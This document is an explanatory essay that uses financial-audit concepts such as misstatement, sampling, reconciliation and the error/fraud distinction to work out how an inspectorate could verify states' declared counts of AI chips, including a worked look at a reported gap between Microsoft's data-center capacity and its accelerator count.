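# Error, Fraud and Materiality in Financial Auditing as a Model for Compute Audits

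## What financial audits do, and what an audit of declared compute would involve

A financial audit is an independent examination of an organization's financial statements, so that investors, lenders and other outsiders can rely on figures they cannot check themselves. A compute audit would examine a declared count of AI chips in the same way. These are the specialized processors, mostly in large data centers, that companies use to train and run AI systems. If governments agreed to limit or disclose how much of this computing capacity they hold, each would want someone to check the others' figures.

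Suppose that a state declares 100,000 AI chips under such an agreement, and that the inspectorate (the body that checks declarations) adds up the suppliers' sales records and gets 112,000. An auditor would first ask which chips each figure covers, on which date, and under whose control, because the two figures may not measure the same thing. Some of the extra chips may have been in transit on the day of the count. Others may have burned out, been sold abroad, or been models that the agreement does not cover. The gap of 12,000 is therefore a discrepancy, meaning a difference whose cause is not yet known. A misstatement is the part of that difference that exists because the declaration is wrong. If 9,000 of the extra chips were in transit, and the agreement counts chips only once an operator has installed them, these sales records are evidence of a misstatement of at most 3,000 chips.

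### Who does what in a financial audit

Under *AS 1000*, the general auditing standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a company's management is responsible for its financial statements, and the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them. The people who rely on that opinion are mostly outsiders: current and potential shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors. For their sake, the auditor must be independent in appearance as well as in fact. An auditor does not count as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would doubt the auditor's impartiality.

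In a compute audit, the declarant (the state or company making the declaration) would take management's place, and the other parties to the agreement would be the users. The analogy fits fairly well, but access is the first difficulty. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), the Irish regulator's version of the international standard on what an audit is for, makes every audit conditional on management accepting responsibility for the statements and the internal controls behind them, and agreeing to give the auditor all relevant records and unrestricted access to staff. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence for even a qualified opinion must disclaim an opinion, which means reporting that no conclusion could be reached, or resign where the law allows it. States would negotiate the wording of such an undertaking closely, and an inspectorate with a treaty mandate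 could hardly resign. It could still disclaim an opinion, so the parties would do well to agree beforehand on what would follow.

IAASA defines a misstatement as a difference between what an organization reports and what its financial reporting framework, the accounting rules it follows, requires it to report. The difference can be in an amount, or in how the organization classifies, presents or discloses an item. It can come from error, which is unintentional, or from fraud, which is deliberate deception. A chip count has no such framework until the parties write one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) borrows its definition of an AI chip from US export controls, which consider total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centers. Without such a definition, an inspectorate could find discrepancies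 in a chip count but would have no basis for calling them misstatements.

### Why an audit is not a guarantee

What the auditor offers is reasonable assurance: a high but not absolute level of confidence that the statements contain no material misstatement, "material" meaning large or serious enough to affect the decisions of the people who rely on them. The auditor gets there by pushing down audit risk, the risk of giving a clean opinion on statements that are materially wrong. A common textbook formula splits that risk in two:

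audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

A company's risk of material misstatement depends on how easily an item goes wrong and how well its own controls would catch the mistake. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work misses a material misstatement. Say the auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5 percent. If she puts the risk of material misstatement at 20 percent, her tests can miss up to one material misstatement in four. If she puts it at 50 percent, they can miss only one in ten, so she needs better evidence. IAASA lets the auditor decide whether to use such a formula and treats the assessment as a matter of judgment, which seems right because nobody measures these inputs precisely.

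IAASA gives several reasons why neither factor ever reaches zero. Many figures in accounts are estimates on which honest people differ. Managers may withhold information, and people who collude can forge documents that an auditor, who is not trained to authenticate them, will accept. The auditor has no power of search, because an audit is not a criminal investigation. The work also has to be finished in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. A material misstatement discovered later therefore does not by itself show that the auditor did a bad job.

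Some parts of a compute audit would be easier than in a financial audit, because auditors would check whether each chip is present and wouldn't have to estimate its resale value. Concealment would be harder to deal with, because the party declaring its compute may be a government with authority over the customs service, the grid operator and the police.

Financial auditors mostly ignore the risk of a false alarm. IAASA excludes from "audit risk" the chance that an auditor declares sound statements to be materially wrong, calling it ordinarily insignificant. That is plausible for a company, because its managers will produce more documentation as soon as they expect an adverse opinion. Between rival states, however, a false alarm could end the agreement. A compute inspectorate would therefore have to set separate acceptable rates for missing violations and for alleging violations that never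 happened.

### What a chip declaration asserts

Auditors test a balance sheet by breaking it into assertions, the specific claims that each figure contains. Reporting $40 million of inventory implies, among other things, that the goods exist, that the company owns them, and that the total is complete. Each of these claims can be false even if the others are true. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, sorts assertions into five categories: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. The international standards use a finer list that names cut-off and classification separately, according to *Key Concept 1 Audit Risk*, a guide by the software vendor Audit Assistant. Auditors may also use their own list if it is sufficient to identify the kinds of misstatement that could occur. Six assertions cover most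 of the ways a chip declaration could be wrong.

| Assertion | What the declaration claims | One way it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Every chip on the list is physically at the stated site | The list still carries 2,000 chips that someone has smuggled out |
| Completeness | No chip that the agreement covers is missing from the list | The declarant leaves out a hall that it leases in another country |
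| Ownership | The declarant owns or controls the chips it lists | A cloud company and its tenant both declare the same chips, or each leaves them to the other |
| Cut-off date | The count includes every chip received by the reporting date and none received later | A shipment that arrived two days before the date goes into the next declaration |
| Classification | Each chip is in the right category | An operator lists data-center AI chips as ordinary graphics cards |
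| Measurement | The total computing capacity follows from the chips by the agreed formula | An operator applies the performance figure of its oldest model to a mixed fleet |

Existence and completeness need tests that run in opposite directions. To test existence, the auditor picks an item from the list and looks for it. To test completeness, she starts with something outside the list, such as a delivery note or a building with an unexplained hum, and checks whether it appears on the list. Under PCAOB standards, the relevance of evidence therefore depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to catch overstatement or understatement.

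Sampling works very well in the first direction. If 1 percent of the chips on a list of 100,000 are missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). The sample has to be random because the PCAOB does not let auditors project results from hand-picked items onto the whole. But no sample from the list can reveal a chip that was never on it. A declarant under a cap would be tempted to understate its chips, whereas a company seeking investors is usually tempted to overstate its assets. A compute audit therefore has to emphasize completeness, which means checking whether the list leaves out any chips.

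*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the policy institute RAND, makes the same split but bases it on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states' nuclear declarations are "correct" and "complete". Under the paper's proposal, owners would declare which large clusters of AI chips they hold and what they use them for, with "large" meaning thousands of high-end chips. If the rule only caps ownership, the paper argues, the verifier doesn't need to check use. After collecting the ownership declarations, it only has to establish that no large cluster is missing from them.

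### The evidence an inspectorate could compare

Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, each assess many methods against a capable state determined to cheat. Their judgments are informed estimates based on the literature and conversations with experts (Baker and colleagues held 18 formal interviews), not on field trials.

**Serial-number counts.** Scher and Thiergart propose that countries report where their AI chips are and keep a registry of owners and locations. International inspectors would then visit the declared data centers and check a random sample of chips against the registry. Scher and Thiergart rate both the registry and the counting as highly feasible within a year. The obstacle is political, because inspectors need permission to enter. A count can also become outdated. The PCAOB warns that observation is evidence only for the moment it takes place, and that people may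 behave differently when watched. An operator could truck the same chips from one hall to the next ahead of the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart would therefore add cameras inside the halls and joint monitoring of everything that passes through the gates. They think the gate monitoring is feasible in under two years.

**Supplier sales records** are the natural starting point for checking that a declaration is complete, since they come from outside it. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, which makes new production comparatively easy to follow. Baker and colleagues would also verify the chain of custody by tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their eventual destruction. The existing stock is harder to trace. Baker and colleagues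 cite an estimate that Nvidia, the largest maker, shipped nearly 4 million data-center processors in 2023 alone. Invoices also identify only the first buyer, who may have resold the chips long ago. If the supplier is a domestic firm controlled by the declarant, its records are not independent.

**Power draw.** Chips use electricity at a roughly known rate, so a meter gives a rough idea of how many are running. Suppose that a chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts. A steady load of 160 megawatts then fits anything from 100,000 chips to about 133,000, and the 112,000 in the sales records is within that range. Baker and colleagues want sensors much closer to the chips, to record whether they use more power than the declared work would need. Keeping the error small might require a sensor for every chip, which means making and installing millions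 of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. They conclude that, even at its best, the method suits agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of computing going unaccounted for.

Scher and Thiergart rate satellite imagery as highly feasible today, while Baker and colleagues class it as only a supplement. These judgments are compatible because anyone with a satellite can photograph a building, but the photograph is unlikely to show whether it is an AI data center or another kind of data center, and sometimes won't even rule out a factory. A builder can also build underground. Images can still give inspectors an address to visit. Scher and Thiergart think that looking for hidden sites might work if the agreement covers only very large ones, above about 50,000 chips. For smaller sites they would rather track chips than search for buildings, particularly as developers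 get better at spreading one training run across many sites.

**On-chip location reports** use the time a chip takes to answer signals from servers in known places to limit how far away it can be. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. That may be enough to show, without a visit, that a chip has not left the continent. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method is two to four years away, mostly for security reasons. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another machine pose as the chip. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about built-in security features in general. They note that lone researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken those of leading companies, and they doubt that current or next-generation chips would withstand an attack by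 a state.

The most readily available evidence comes from people. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient alone. Three are technical: security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power. The three human layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until a good deal more research is done. The human layers could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team. A financial auditor would share the doubt about interviews, since the PCAOB does not accept answers from company staff as sufficient evidence by themselves.

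Baker and colleagues include actual financial audits among their supplements. Forgers can fake documents, but a large undeclared purchase leaves a large gap in the accounts. At the $30,000 per chip that they use for a popular Nvidia model, 12,000 undeclared chips would cost $360 million, which someone would have to account for in their books.

Adding more methods does not automatically make violations easier to catch. A cheat picks the weakest point, so, as Baker and colleagues observe, the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it where the system is easiest to evade. Serial numbers, cameras and rack sensors at declared sites could all agree and still miss an undeclared site. When sources disagree, the PCAOB requires an auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict. In the same situation, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification,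 then investigating the suspect site or organization more intensively, then demanding more intrusive access, and in extreme cases requiring the declarant to switch clusters off during the inquiry.

### What exists now

No international inspectorate of this kind exists. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, they knew of no central tracking of AI chips, only public estimates with wide uncertainty. The nearest current practice is national export control, in which a government checks the buyers of chips that its own companies sell. Under the US rule of November 2026, for example, the need for a license can depend on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The seller's government checks individual transactions for its own purposes. These checks can establish whether a given buyer may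 have the chips, but they do not produce a count of what a country holds, and the buyer's government has made no declaration to test.

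## Testing whether a discrepancy is real

Auditors can wait to decide between error and fraud until someone has shown that a figure is wrong. Most gaps between two counts have more ordinary causes, such as differences in coverage or dates, or imprecise measurement. Accountants check for these causes with a reconciliation, a schedule that starts from one figure and adjusts for each known difference to see whether the result matches the other figure.

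Take again the state that declares 100,000 chips while its suppliers' sales records add up to 112,000. Of the 12,000-chip difference, 9,000 were in transit on the reporting date. Suppose another 1,800 are a model too weak for the agreement to cover, which leaves 1,200 unexplained. But sales records also contain mistakes, such as an order that a distributor reports twice or one that the customer later cancelled. If the inspectorate knows from earlier checks that such totals can be off by 1,500 chips either way, these mistakes alone could explain the remaining 1,200, so the remainder is only weak evidence of undeclared chips.

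It doesn't show that the declaration is right, either, because a secret stock of 1,200 chips would leave the same remainder. An inspectorate can't detect a stock that small from these records, so it needs a more sensitive test if it is worried about 1,200 chips.

Each line of the schedule also needs its own evidence. If a declarant lists 9,000 chips as in transit, it should provide shipping documents, and the chips should be in a data hall a few weeks later. Otherwise a declarant could explain away any gap by listing enough innocent causes.

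### Comparing a figure with an expectation

Auditors often have no second count to reconcile a figure with. They then predict the figure from related data, which they call an analytical procedure. A hotel's room income, for instance, should be close to the number of rooms times the average occupancy times the average price. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, breaks the method into four steps: develop an independent expectation, decide how large a difference would be significant, calculate the actual difference, and investigate if it exceeds that limit.

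For a chip site, the obvious thing to predict is the electricity bill. Say an operator declares 20,000 chips. The inspectorate expects each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, to draw 1.4 kilowatts at full load, and expects the site to average 80 percent of full load. Over a month of 720 hours the site should use

20,000 × 1.4 kW × 0.8 × 720 h ≈ 16.1 million kilowatt-hours, or 16.1 gigawatt-hours.

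Before it sees the bill, the inspectorate decides to accept a difference of 10 percent, which corresponds to 2,000 chips. The bill is for 19.4 gigawatt-hours. That is 3.3 gigawatt-hours, or about 20 percent, more than expected and enough to run about 4,000 undeclared chips, so the inspectors ask about it. The operator answers that one hall contains ordinary servers, and a separate meter on that hall shows 2.4 gigawatt-hours. The remaining 0.9 gigawatt-hours is under the limit, so the inspectors stop there.

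Auditors should fix the limit before they see the size of the gap. Otherwise, someone who has already seen a 20 percent gap can find a reason why 20 percent is normal for this kind of site, and someone who distrusts the operator can find 5 percent suspicious.

The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditing in the UK, adds two conditions on the expectation. Auditors must evaluate the data behind it, including the data's source and the controls over its preparation. They must also assess whether the expectation is precise enough to reveal a misstatement that could matter, alone or together with others. The electricity test above would fail the second condition if the parties cared about a discrepancy of 1,000 chips, because its tolerance is 2,000 chips.

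The first condition matters because an expectation built from the operator's own figures partly tests the declaration against itself. Suppose the operator supplied the figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, but the chips actually draw 1.2. The electricity bill expected for 20,000 chips would then cover 23,333, so the operator could run 3,333 undeclared chips without creating a discrepancy.

### Microsoft's gigawatts and its chips

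In August 2026 the Guardian published a comparison of this type, between the capacity of Microsoft's data centers and the number of AI accelerators (the same specialized chips) in internal company documents. According to ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), a Russian trade site's account of the investigation, the documents showed about 2.2 million accelerators in use, and the capacity implied far more.

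The higher estimate starts from an internal presentation from 2024 that put Microsoft's installed data-center capacity at 5 gigawatts. The company's reporting indicates that it has added 5 more during its AI expansion. If all 10 gigawatts served AI, Microsoft should have had around 6.4 million accelerators. The lower estimate starts from evidence that only 1.23 gigawatts served AI in 2024. Adding the same 5 gives 6.23 gigawatts, or about 4 million accelerators.

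Dividing capacity by chips gives about 1.56 kilowatts per accelerator in both cases. That is a bit over twice the 700 watts that ServerNews gives for Nvidia's H100, the most common model in Microsoft's fleet, and the extra presumably covers the rest of the server and the cooling. The two estimates differ mainly in how much of Microsoft's capacity they assume is for AI. The resulting gap is 2.4 million accelerators, more than the whole count they are supposed to test. An auditor would have trouble meeting the Financial Reporting Council's precision requirement with an expectation that varies this much.

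Non-AI load could account for more of the discrepancy than any other explanation. ServerNews notes that some of the 10 gigawatts may serve other cloud services. A month later, Bloomberg reported that only about 2 of the roughly 12 gigawatts Microsoft owns or leases are for AI chips, according to a summary in the newsletter *‘Business as Usual’ in AI. Microsoft, Oracle & SpaceX. ARD #161* (Parekh, 2026). Most of the rest runs databases, apps and other ordinary computing. Repeating the division with 2 gigawatts reverses the discrepancy.

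| Capacity taken to serve AI | Accelerators expected at 1.56 kW each | Compared with the 2.2 million in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW, all capacity | 6.4 million | 4.2 million too few in the documents |
| 6.23 GW, the lower estimate | 4.0 million | 1.8 million too few |
| 2 GW, the Bloomberg figure relayed by Parekh | 1.3 million | 0.9 million too many |

The last row isn't a cause for concern, because two gigawatts spread over 2.2 million chips is about 900 watts each, which is plausible if Bloomberg's figure leaves out cooling. But it shows how much the result depends on one input that outsiders can't observe. Microsoft told Bloomberg that the planning numbers were inaccurate but would not give the correct ones.

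Timing could account for part of the gap too. ServerNews reports that in April Microsoft described its large Fairwater site in Wisconsin as coming online, although satellite images showed only part of it working, and that in May the company acknowledged it had not yet launched. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) reports that the first Wisconsin facility became fully operational in June, and that Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity in the quarter it reported on in July. The chip count dates from the middle of the year. One gigawatt can power about 640,000 accelerators at 1.56 kilowatts each, so a capacity figure one quarter ahead of the chip count could create a difference of that size if all the new capacity were for AI.

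Another possible explanation is that some chips are in storage. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* takes its title from a podcast remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who complained that he lacked the power to plug them in. Storage is a good explanation for a different gap in the same investigation. ServerNews reports that Nvidia's public statements suggested Microsoft should have about a million of the newer Blackwell chips, while an internal document showed fewer than half that many installed. Chips in a warehouse would count toward Nvidia's total but not the installed total. Storage doesn't explain the gap in gigawatts well, because a company whose chips are waiting for electricity should have full data centers, unless its capacity figure includes buildings that aren't ready.

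Partner capacity can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. ServerNews points out that the internal documents may omit some of the data centers that Microsoft runs in connection with OpenAI. If the 10 gigawatts includes their power, the chip count looks too low. Microsoft also rents from "neoclouds", companies that specialize in AI computing. One such deal, with the British startup Nscale, gives it access to about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at sites in Britain, Norway, Portugal and Texas, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). If the 2.2 million includes rented chips but the capacity excludes the buildings they are in, the unexplained gap is larger than it looks. Someone therefore has to define which chips count as Microsoft's before comparing the chip count with the capacity.

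Even "capacity" is ambiguous, because it can mean power for the servers or power for the whole site, which is higher because the site also has to cool them. *Microsoft to double new data center capacity this year*, in Data Center Dynamics, describes an earlier leaked document with a plan to add a gigawatt of server power in six months. That figure is also a weaker basis for an expectation than a meter reading, because it was only planned.

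Microsoft rejected the Guardian's estimates as inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions. A company representative said that Microsoft uses many kinds of chip, both its own and models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, along with other equipment. This variety is a fair objection to dividing by a single wattage, but it can't explain the gap by itself. For 2.2 million accelerators to account for 10 gigawatts, each would have to draw about 4.5 kilowatts, more than six times the rating of an H100. Even the lower estimate would require 2.8 kilowatts each. Microsoft did not say which assumptions were wrong, and it doesn't publish a count of its chips.

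None of this is a misstatement, because Microsoft had made no declaration of its accelerators, and nothing in the comparison suggests misconduct. The most likely explanation is that ordinary computing uses much of the capacity, with late sites and partner arrangements adding smaller differences. Some of the experts cited by ServerNews suspect that the AI build-out has gone more slowly than expected, which would be a commercial disappointment. An inspectorate could resolve most of the discrepancy with three documents that a newspaper has no right to demand: a breakdown of capacity by use, a list of sites with the dates they started running, and the contracts for rented chips.

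### What kind of misstatement is left

If a declaration exists and a difference remains after the reconciliation, the inspectorate can begin to treat the difference as a misstatement. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) suggests distinguishing three kinds of misstatement by how the auditor knows about them.

A misstatement is factual when there is no doubt about it. For example, an operator lists 5,000 chips in a hall, the inspectors count 4,800, and the operator finds that a clerk entered one delivery of 200 twice, so both sides agree that the correct number is 4,800.

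A judgmental misstatement comes from a decision by management that the auditor considers unreasonable or inappropriate. Suppose the agreement covers chips that are "available for use", and the operator leaves out 3,000 spares because they are in boxes. The inspectors conclude that the spares are available because technicians could install them in a day. Both sides agree on the physical facts but disagree about what "available for use" means. Another count won't help, so the parties need someone to interpret the wording.

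A projected misstatement is an auditor's estimate of the total misstatement in a population, based on what the auditor found in a sample. If inspectors look for 298 randomly chosen chips out of 100,000 and can't find 3 of them, their best estimate is that about 1,000 are missing (3 ÷ 298 × 100,000). The inspectors can identify the three chips they couldn't find by serial number, but they have only inferred the other 997 or so and can't tell which chips those are.

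This affects what the inspectorate can ask for. A declarant can correct the double entry the same afternoon, but it can't strike 997 unidentified chips off a list. The Financial Reporting Council lets auditors ask management to examine the whole population, find the cause of the misstatement, and establish the actual amount. The auditor must then do more testing to see whether any misstatement remains. An operator with 100,000 chips would presumably scan every rack, and the inspectors would draw a fresh sample from the corrected list.

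The cause of a discrepancy can matter more than the amount first found. The Financial Reporting Council warns that a misstatement may not be isolated, particularly when it comes from a breakdown in internal control or an unsuitable assumption applied across the organization. If a clerk accidentally entered 200 chips twice, the error is probably limited to those 200 chips, but if the inventory software duplicates every delivery that arrives in two trucks, the inspectors have to check every such delivery.

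Any of the three can come from error or fraud. A sample with three missing chips looks the same whether the operator lost them or sold them to a smuggler.

### How many chips to check

A random sample of about 300 has a 95 percent chance of exposing a 1 percent shortfall, and the formula behind that figure works for other shortfalls too. Each check has a 99 percent chance of landing on a chip that is there, so the chance that n checks in a row all do so is 0.99^n. That has to fall to 5 percent:

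0.99^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.

For a missing share of 0.1 percent, the same formula gives a sample of 2,994 chips. The exact answer for a population of 100,000 is a little lower, about 2,950, because inspectors don't check the same chip twice, so each chip they find raises the share of missing chips among those left to check.

| Chips missing from a list of 100,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
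|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 298 |
| 100 (0.1%) | about 2,950 |
| 10 (0.01%) | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The size of the list hardly affects the number of checks needed. If 1 percent of a million chips were missing, fewer than 300 checks would still be enough. The number depends mainly on the smallest shortfall the inspectorate wants to catch. Catching a shortfall one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many checks, though this ratio no longer holds once the sample is a large part of the list.

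Inspectors need to word a clean result carefully, because it rules out only large shortfalls. If 298 checks find no missing chips, inspectors can rule out a shortfall of 1,000 or more at 95 percent confidence, but the same checks would fail to detect a shortfall of 100 about three times in four. If three of the 298 chips are missing, the projected shortfall is about 1,000, but the result is consistent with anything from roughly 200 to 2,900. A range that wide is a weak basis for a treaty dispute and a good reason to extend the sample before announcing a number.

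All of this assumes that the inspectors choose chips one by one from the entire list. In a real data center, it is much easier to open a rack and read every serial number in it. Suppose the 100,000 chips are listed as being in 1,000 racks of 100, but ten of the racks are empty. Opening three random racks would let the inspectors check 300 listed chips, about as many as before, but the chance that at least one of the racks is empty is only 3 percent. Chips go missing in batches because people steal, sell and move them that way, so inspectors who sample whole racks have to open many of them.

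### False alarms and missed violations

Inspectors also make mistakes about the chips they do check. The Financial Reporting Council distinguishes sampling risk, the chance that an unlucky sample misrepresents the whole, from non-sampling risk, which covers every other reason a misstatement goes undetected, such as a misread label.

Inspectors can also wrongly record a present chip as missing, because a label has worn off or a technician swapped a board and didn't update the list. Suppose this happens with one present chip in a thousand, and that the declarant is honest and all 100,000 chips are there. In 298 checks, the inspectors still have a 26 percent chance of recording at least one chip as missing. In 2,950 checks, the chance is 95 percent. So if they check enough chips to catch a shortfall of 0.1 percent, they will almost always record a missing chip, even when every chip is there.

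The remedy is to look again before recording a miss. If the second look had the same error rate as the first and its errors were independent, both would fail on the same chip only once in a million, and the chance of a false miss in 2,950 checks would drop to about 0.3 percent. But scanning the same worn label again will fail for the same reason, so the second look should use another method, such as having the chip report its identity electronically.

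When the inspectorate relies on estimates from power or sales data, the tolerable difference it sets determines how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses hidden chips. Suppose that its estimates follow a bell curve around the true number, with a standard error of 5,000 chips. If it investigates only when the estimate exceeds the declaration by more than 10,000, an honest declarant faces a false alarm about 2 percent of the time, but a declarant hiding 10,000 chips escapes half the time. Lowering the limit to 5,000 cuts the chance of escape to about 16 percent but raises the chance of a false alarm to about 16 percent. With this standard error, no limit makes both chances small. If the inspectorate could halve the standard error to 2,500 by measuring better, a limit of 5,000 would hold both to about 2 percent.

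Even with a good test, the share of alarms that are false depends on how common violations are. If 20 of 1,000 site declarations a year conceal something, a test that catches 95 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest sites will raise 68 alarms, 19 real and 49 false. About seven in ten of the flagged sites would be innocent. An alarm from such a test is a good reason to send a second team, but not to accuse the site publicly.

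### Looking for chips that nobody declared

All of these samples come from the declared list, so even a large sample tests existence and not completeness. Inspectors could find every one of the 100,000 declared chips and learn nothing about another 50,000 in a building that the declarant left off the list.

Comparing totals can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a declaration still includes 5,000 chips that the operator scrapped last year and omits 5,000 that it has just installed in a new hall. The list contains 10,000 mistakes, but the total is correct, and if the old and new chips use about the same power, so is the expected electricity bill. Finding the mistakes requires checking, chip by chip, that the operator still has every chip on the list and that every chip it has is listed.

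Financial auditors have the same difficulty with debts. A company that wants to look healthy leaves bills out of its accounts, and checking the recorded bills won't reveal the missing ones. Auditors therefore search for unrecorded liabilities using evidence from outside the ledger. They check what each payment in the weeks after the year-end was for, since a January payment for goods that arrived in December points to a debt that belonged in the December accounts. They look for delivery notes without a matching invoice. They also compare suppliers' statements with the company's records, including statements from regular suppliers to which the company supposedly owes nothing, because an omitted debt can leave a small or zero balance in those records.

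For chips, the supplier's sales ledger serves the same purpose as those statements. The inspectorate can first calculate the expected total for the whole country. If the last verified count was 80,000 chips, suppliers have since delivered 35,000, and there is evidence that owners sold 6,000 abroad and destroyed 2,000, the new declaration should be 107,000. If the declaration is 100,000, the remaining 7,000 chips need to be explained.

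Inspectors can then check individual chips by drawing serial numbers at random from the supplier's shipments and tracing each one forward. Each chip should either be on the declared list or have proof of where it went, such as a buyer's confirmation of the resale, a customs record or a certificate of destruction. The sampling formula also works in this direction, where the result gives evidence about whether the declared list is complete, though only for chips that the supplier recorded.

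A sample drawn from the ledger of sales to customers in the declaring state will miss any chip that a trading company bought in a third country and shipped on. To catch those chips, the inspectorate has to sample from the supplier's worldwide sales and ask where each sampled chip is now, which requires cooperation from buyers in states that may have nothing to do with the dispute. I expect this to be the hardest permission to get, but it is probably more useful than additional visits to declared halls.

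Records of later events also help, just as later payments help auditors check debts. A data hall that begins drawing power on January 10 very likely had its chips in the country on December 31. Inspectors can ask the grid operator for a list of all large connections that started up after the reporting date and check whether each building was declared.

These methods cannot detect chips that left no trace in any outside record. A state with its own chip factory could keep part of the output off the books from the first day, leaving the inspectorate no accurate ledger to start from. The inspectorate would have to estimate the factory's possible output from its equipment and materials, and compare that with the output it reported. This is again an analytical procedure, with the same imprecision.

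## Error and fraud: what separates them

Intent separates fraud from error, so inspectors who find that a declaration is wrong still don't know which it is. A clerk who accidentally enters an item twice and a manager who forges a delivery note can produce the same wrong number.

The main international definition of fraud comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards Ireland, the UK and many other countries adopt with local changes. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) defines fraud as an intentional act by managers, directors, employees or third parties that uses deception "to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". For US listed companies, PCAOB's *AS 2401* defines fraud as an intentional act that results in a material misstatement in the audited statements. PCAOB's *AS 2810* defines error as unintentional misstatement.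 *Auditors Responsibility to Consider Fraud*, from the Kenyan accountants' institute ICPAK, lists a mistake in processing data and an incorrect estimate as examples of error.

The international definition of fraud requires deception and an advantage, while the US one requires a material misstatement. An inspectorate would probably do better with the international version, because it could then treat whether someone lied and whether the lie mattered as separate questions. Even a small intentional misstatement can matter for reasons other than its size.

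The revised international standard still distinguishes fraud from error by intent. Announcing the revision in July 2025, the IAASB (2025) said the changes clarified auditors' responsibilities for fraud and responded to public concern about their role in detecting it. The revised standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so for a company whose year starts in January, it first applies to the audit of the 2027 accounts. The American Institute of CPAs, which writes the standards for most US audits outside the PCAOB's remit, approved its own new fraud standard in August 2026, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud*.

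### Why auditors look for fraud but do not rule on it

A false figure misleads investors whatever its cause, so auditors have to look for fraud as well as honest mistakes. Tests for mistakes won't necessarily catch fraud. A clerk who enters a delivery twice leaves two identical entries for the auditor to find, but a manager who invents a delivery will also invent the paperwork, and may persuade the supplier to confirm it. The IAASB therefore considers the risk of missing a material misstatement higher for fraud than for error, and higher for fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can override the controls that would stop their staff. In the United States, as the SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* explains, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act also requires every audit to include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that directly and materially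 affect the figures.

The IAASB and the PCAOB both state that auditors do not decide whether fraud has occurred in law. A legal finding requires proof of what a particular person knew, and that person must have a chance to answer. Auditors cannot compel testimony. The PCAOB adds in a footnote that an audit "is not designed to determine intent".

This fits a little awkwardly with another PCAOB rule. If an auditor believes that a misstatement might be intentional, and that its effect could be material or is hard to determine, she must gather more evidence on whether fraud has occurred or is likely to have occurred. In practice she forms a working suspicion and leaves the verdict to courts and regulators. The PCAOB also lets her write "irregularity" or "intentional misstatement" instead of "fraud" where readers might take that word in its legal sense.

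An inspectorate could use the same option. It can report that staff at a site altered 40 delivery notes, because it has the notes as evidence. If it reported that a state committed fraud, it would be accusing people it may never have met.

Suspected fraud affects an audit well before any verdict. If inspectors suspect that a site manager forged a delivery note for 200 chips, they have reason to doubt every document he gave them, and the problem may extend far beyond those chips. A clerk's typing mistake gives them little reason to suspect dishonesty in the rest of the file.

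### False reporting and theft

Auditors distinguish two kinds of fraud. In fraudulent financial reporting, someone falsifies records, omits information or deliberately misapplies accounting rules to deceive the people who read the financial statements. The other kind is misappropriation of assets, which mostly means theft. The PCAOB's examples of goods that thieves can easily turn into cash are bearer bonds, diamonds and computer chips. That text dates from 2002, and a single AI chip has since come to cost $30,000.

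Suppose two operators each declare 20,000 chips. The first has 23,000 and is concealing 3,000 to stay under a cap. The second has 19,500, because a warehouse manager sold 500 and left them on the inventory. Both counts are wrong, but the first operator gains from its misstatement and the second is a victim. The first operator's closest match among the IAASB's examples of false reporting is a public body that underreports its spending because a statute limits how much it can spend.

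Inspectors can't rely on concealment making the declaration too low and theft making it too high, as they do in this example. If the warehouse manager takes the 500 chips off the truck before anyone enters them on the inventory, the supplier's ledger will show 500 more than the declaration, as it would if the operator were hiding them. A declarant with 3,000 chips at a secret site could also report them stolen. Inspectors would then want to know whether it told the police before anyone asked about the chips, and whether the investigation looks real.

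Theft can also lead to false reporting. Suppose the warehouse manager steals 500 chips. The operator's director learns in March that they are gone but, to avoid embarrassment, signs a declaration in June that still lists them. The director is responsible for the false declaration, even though the manager committed the theft.

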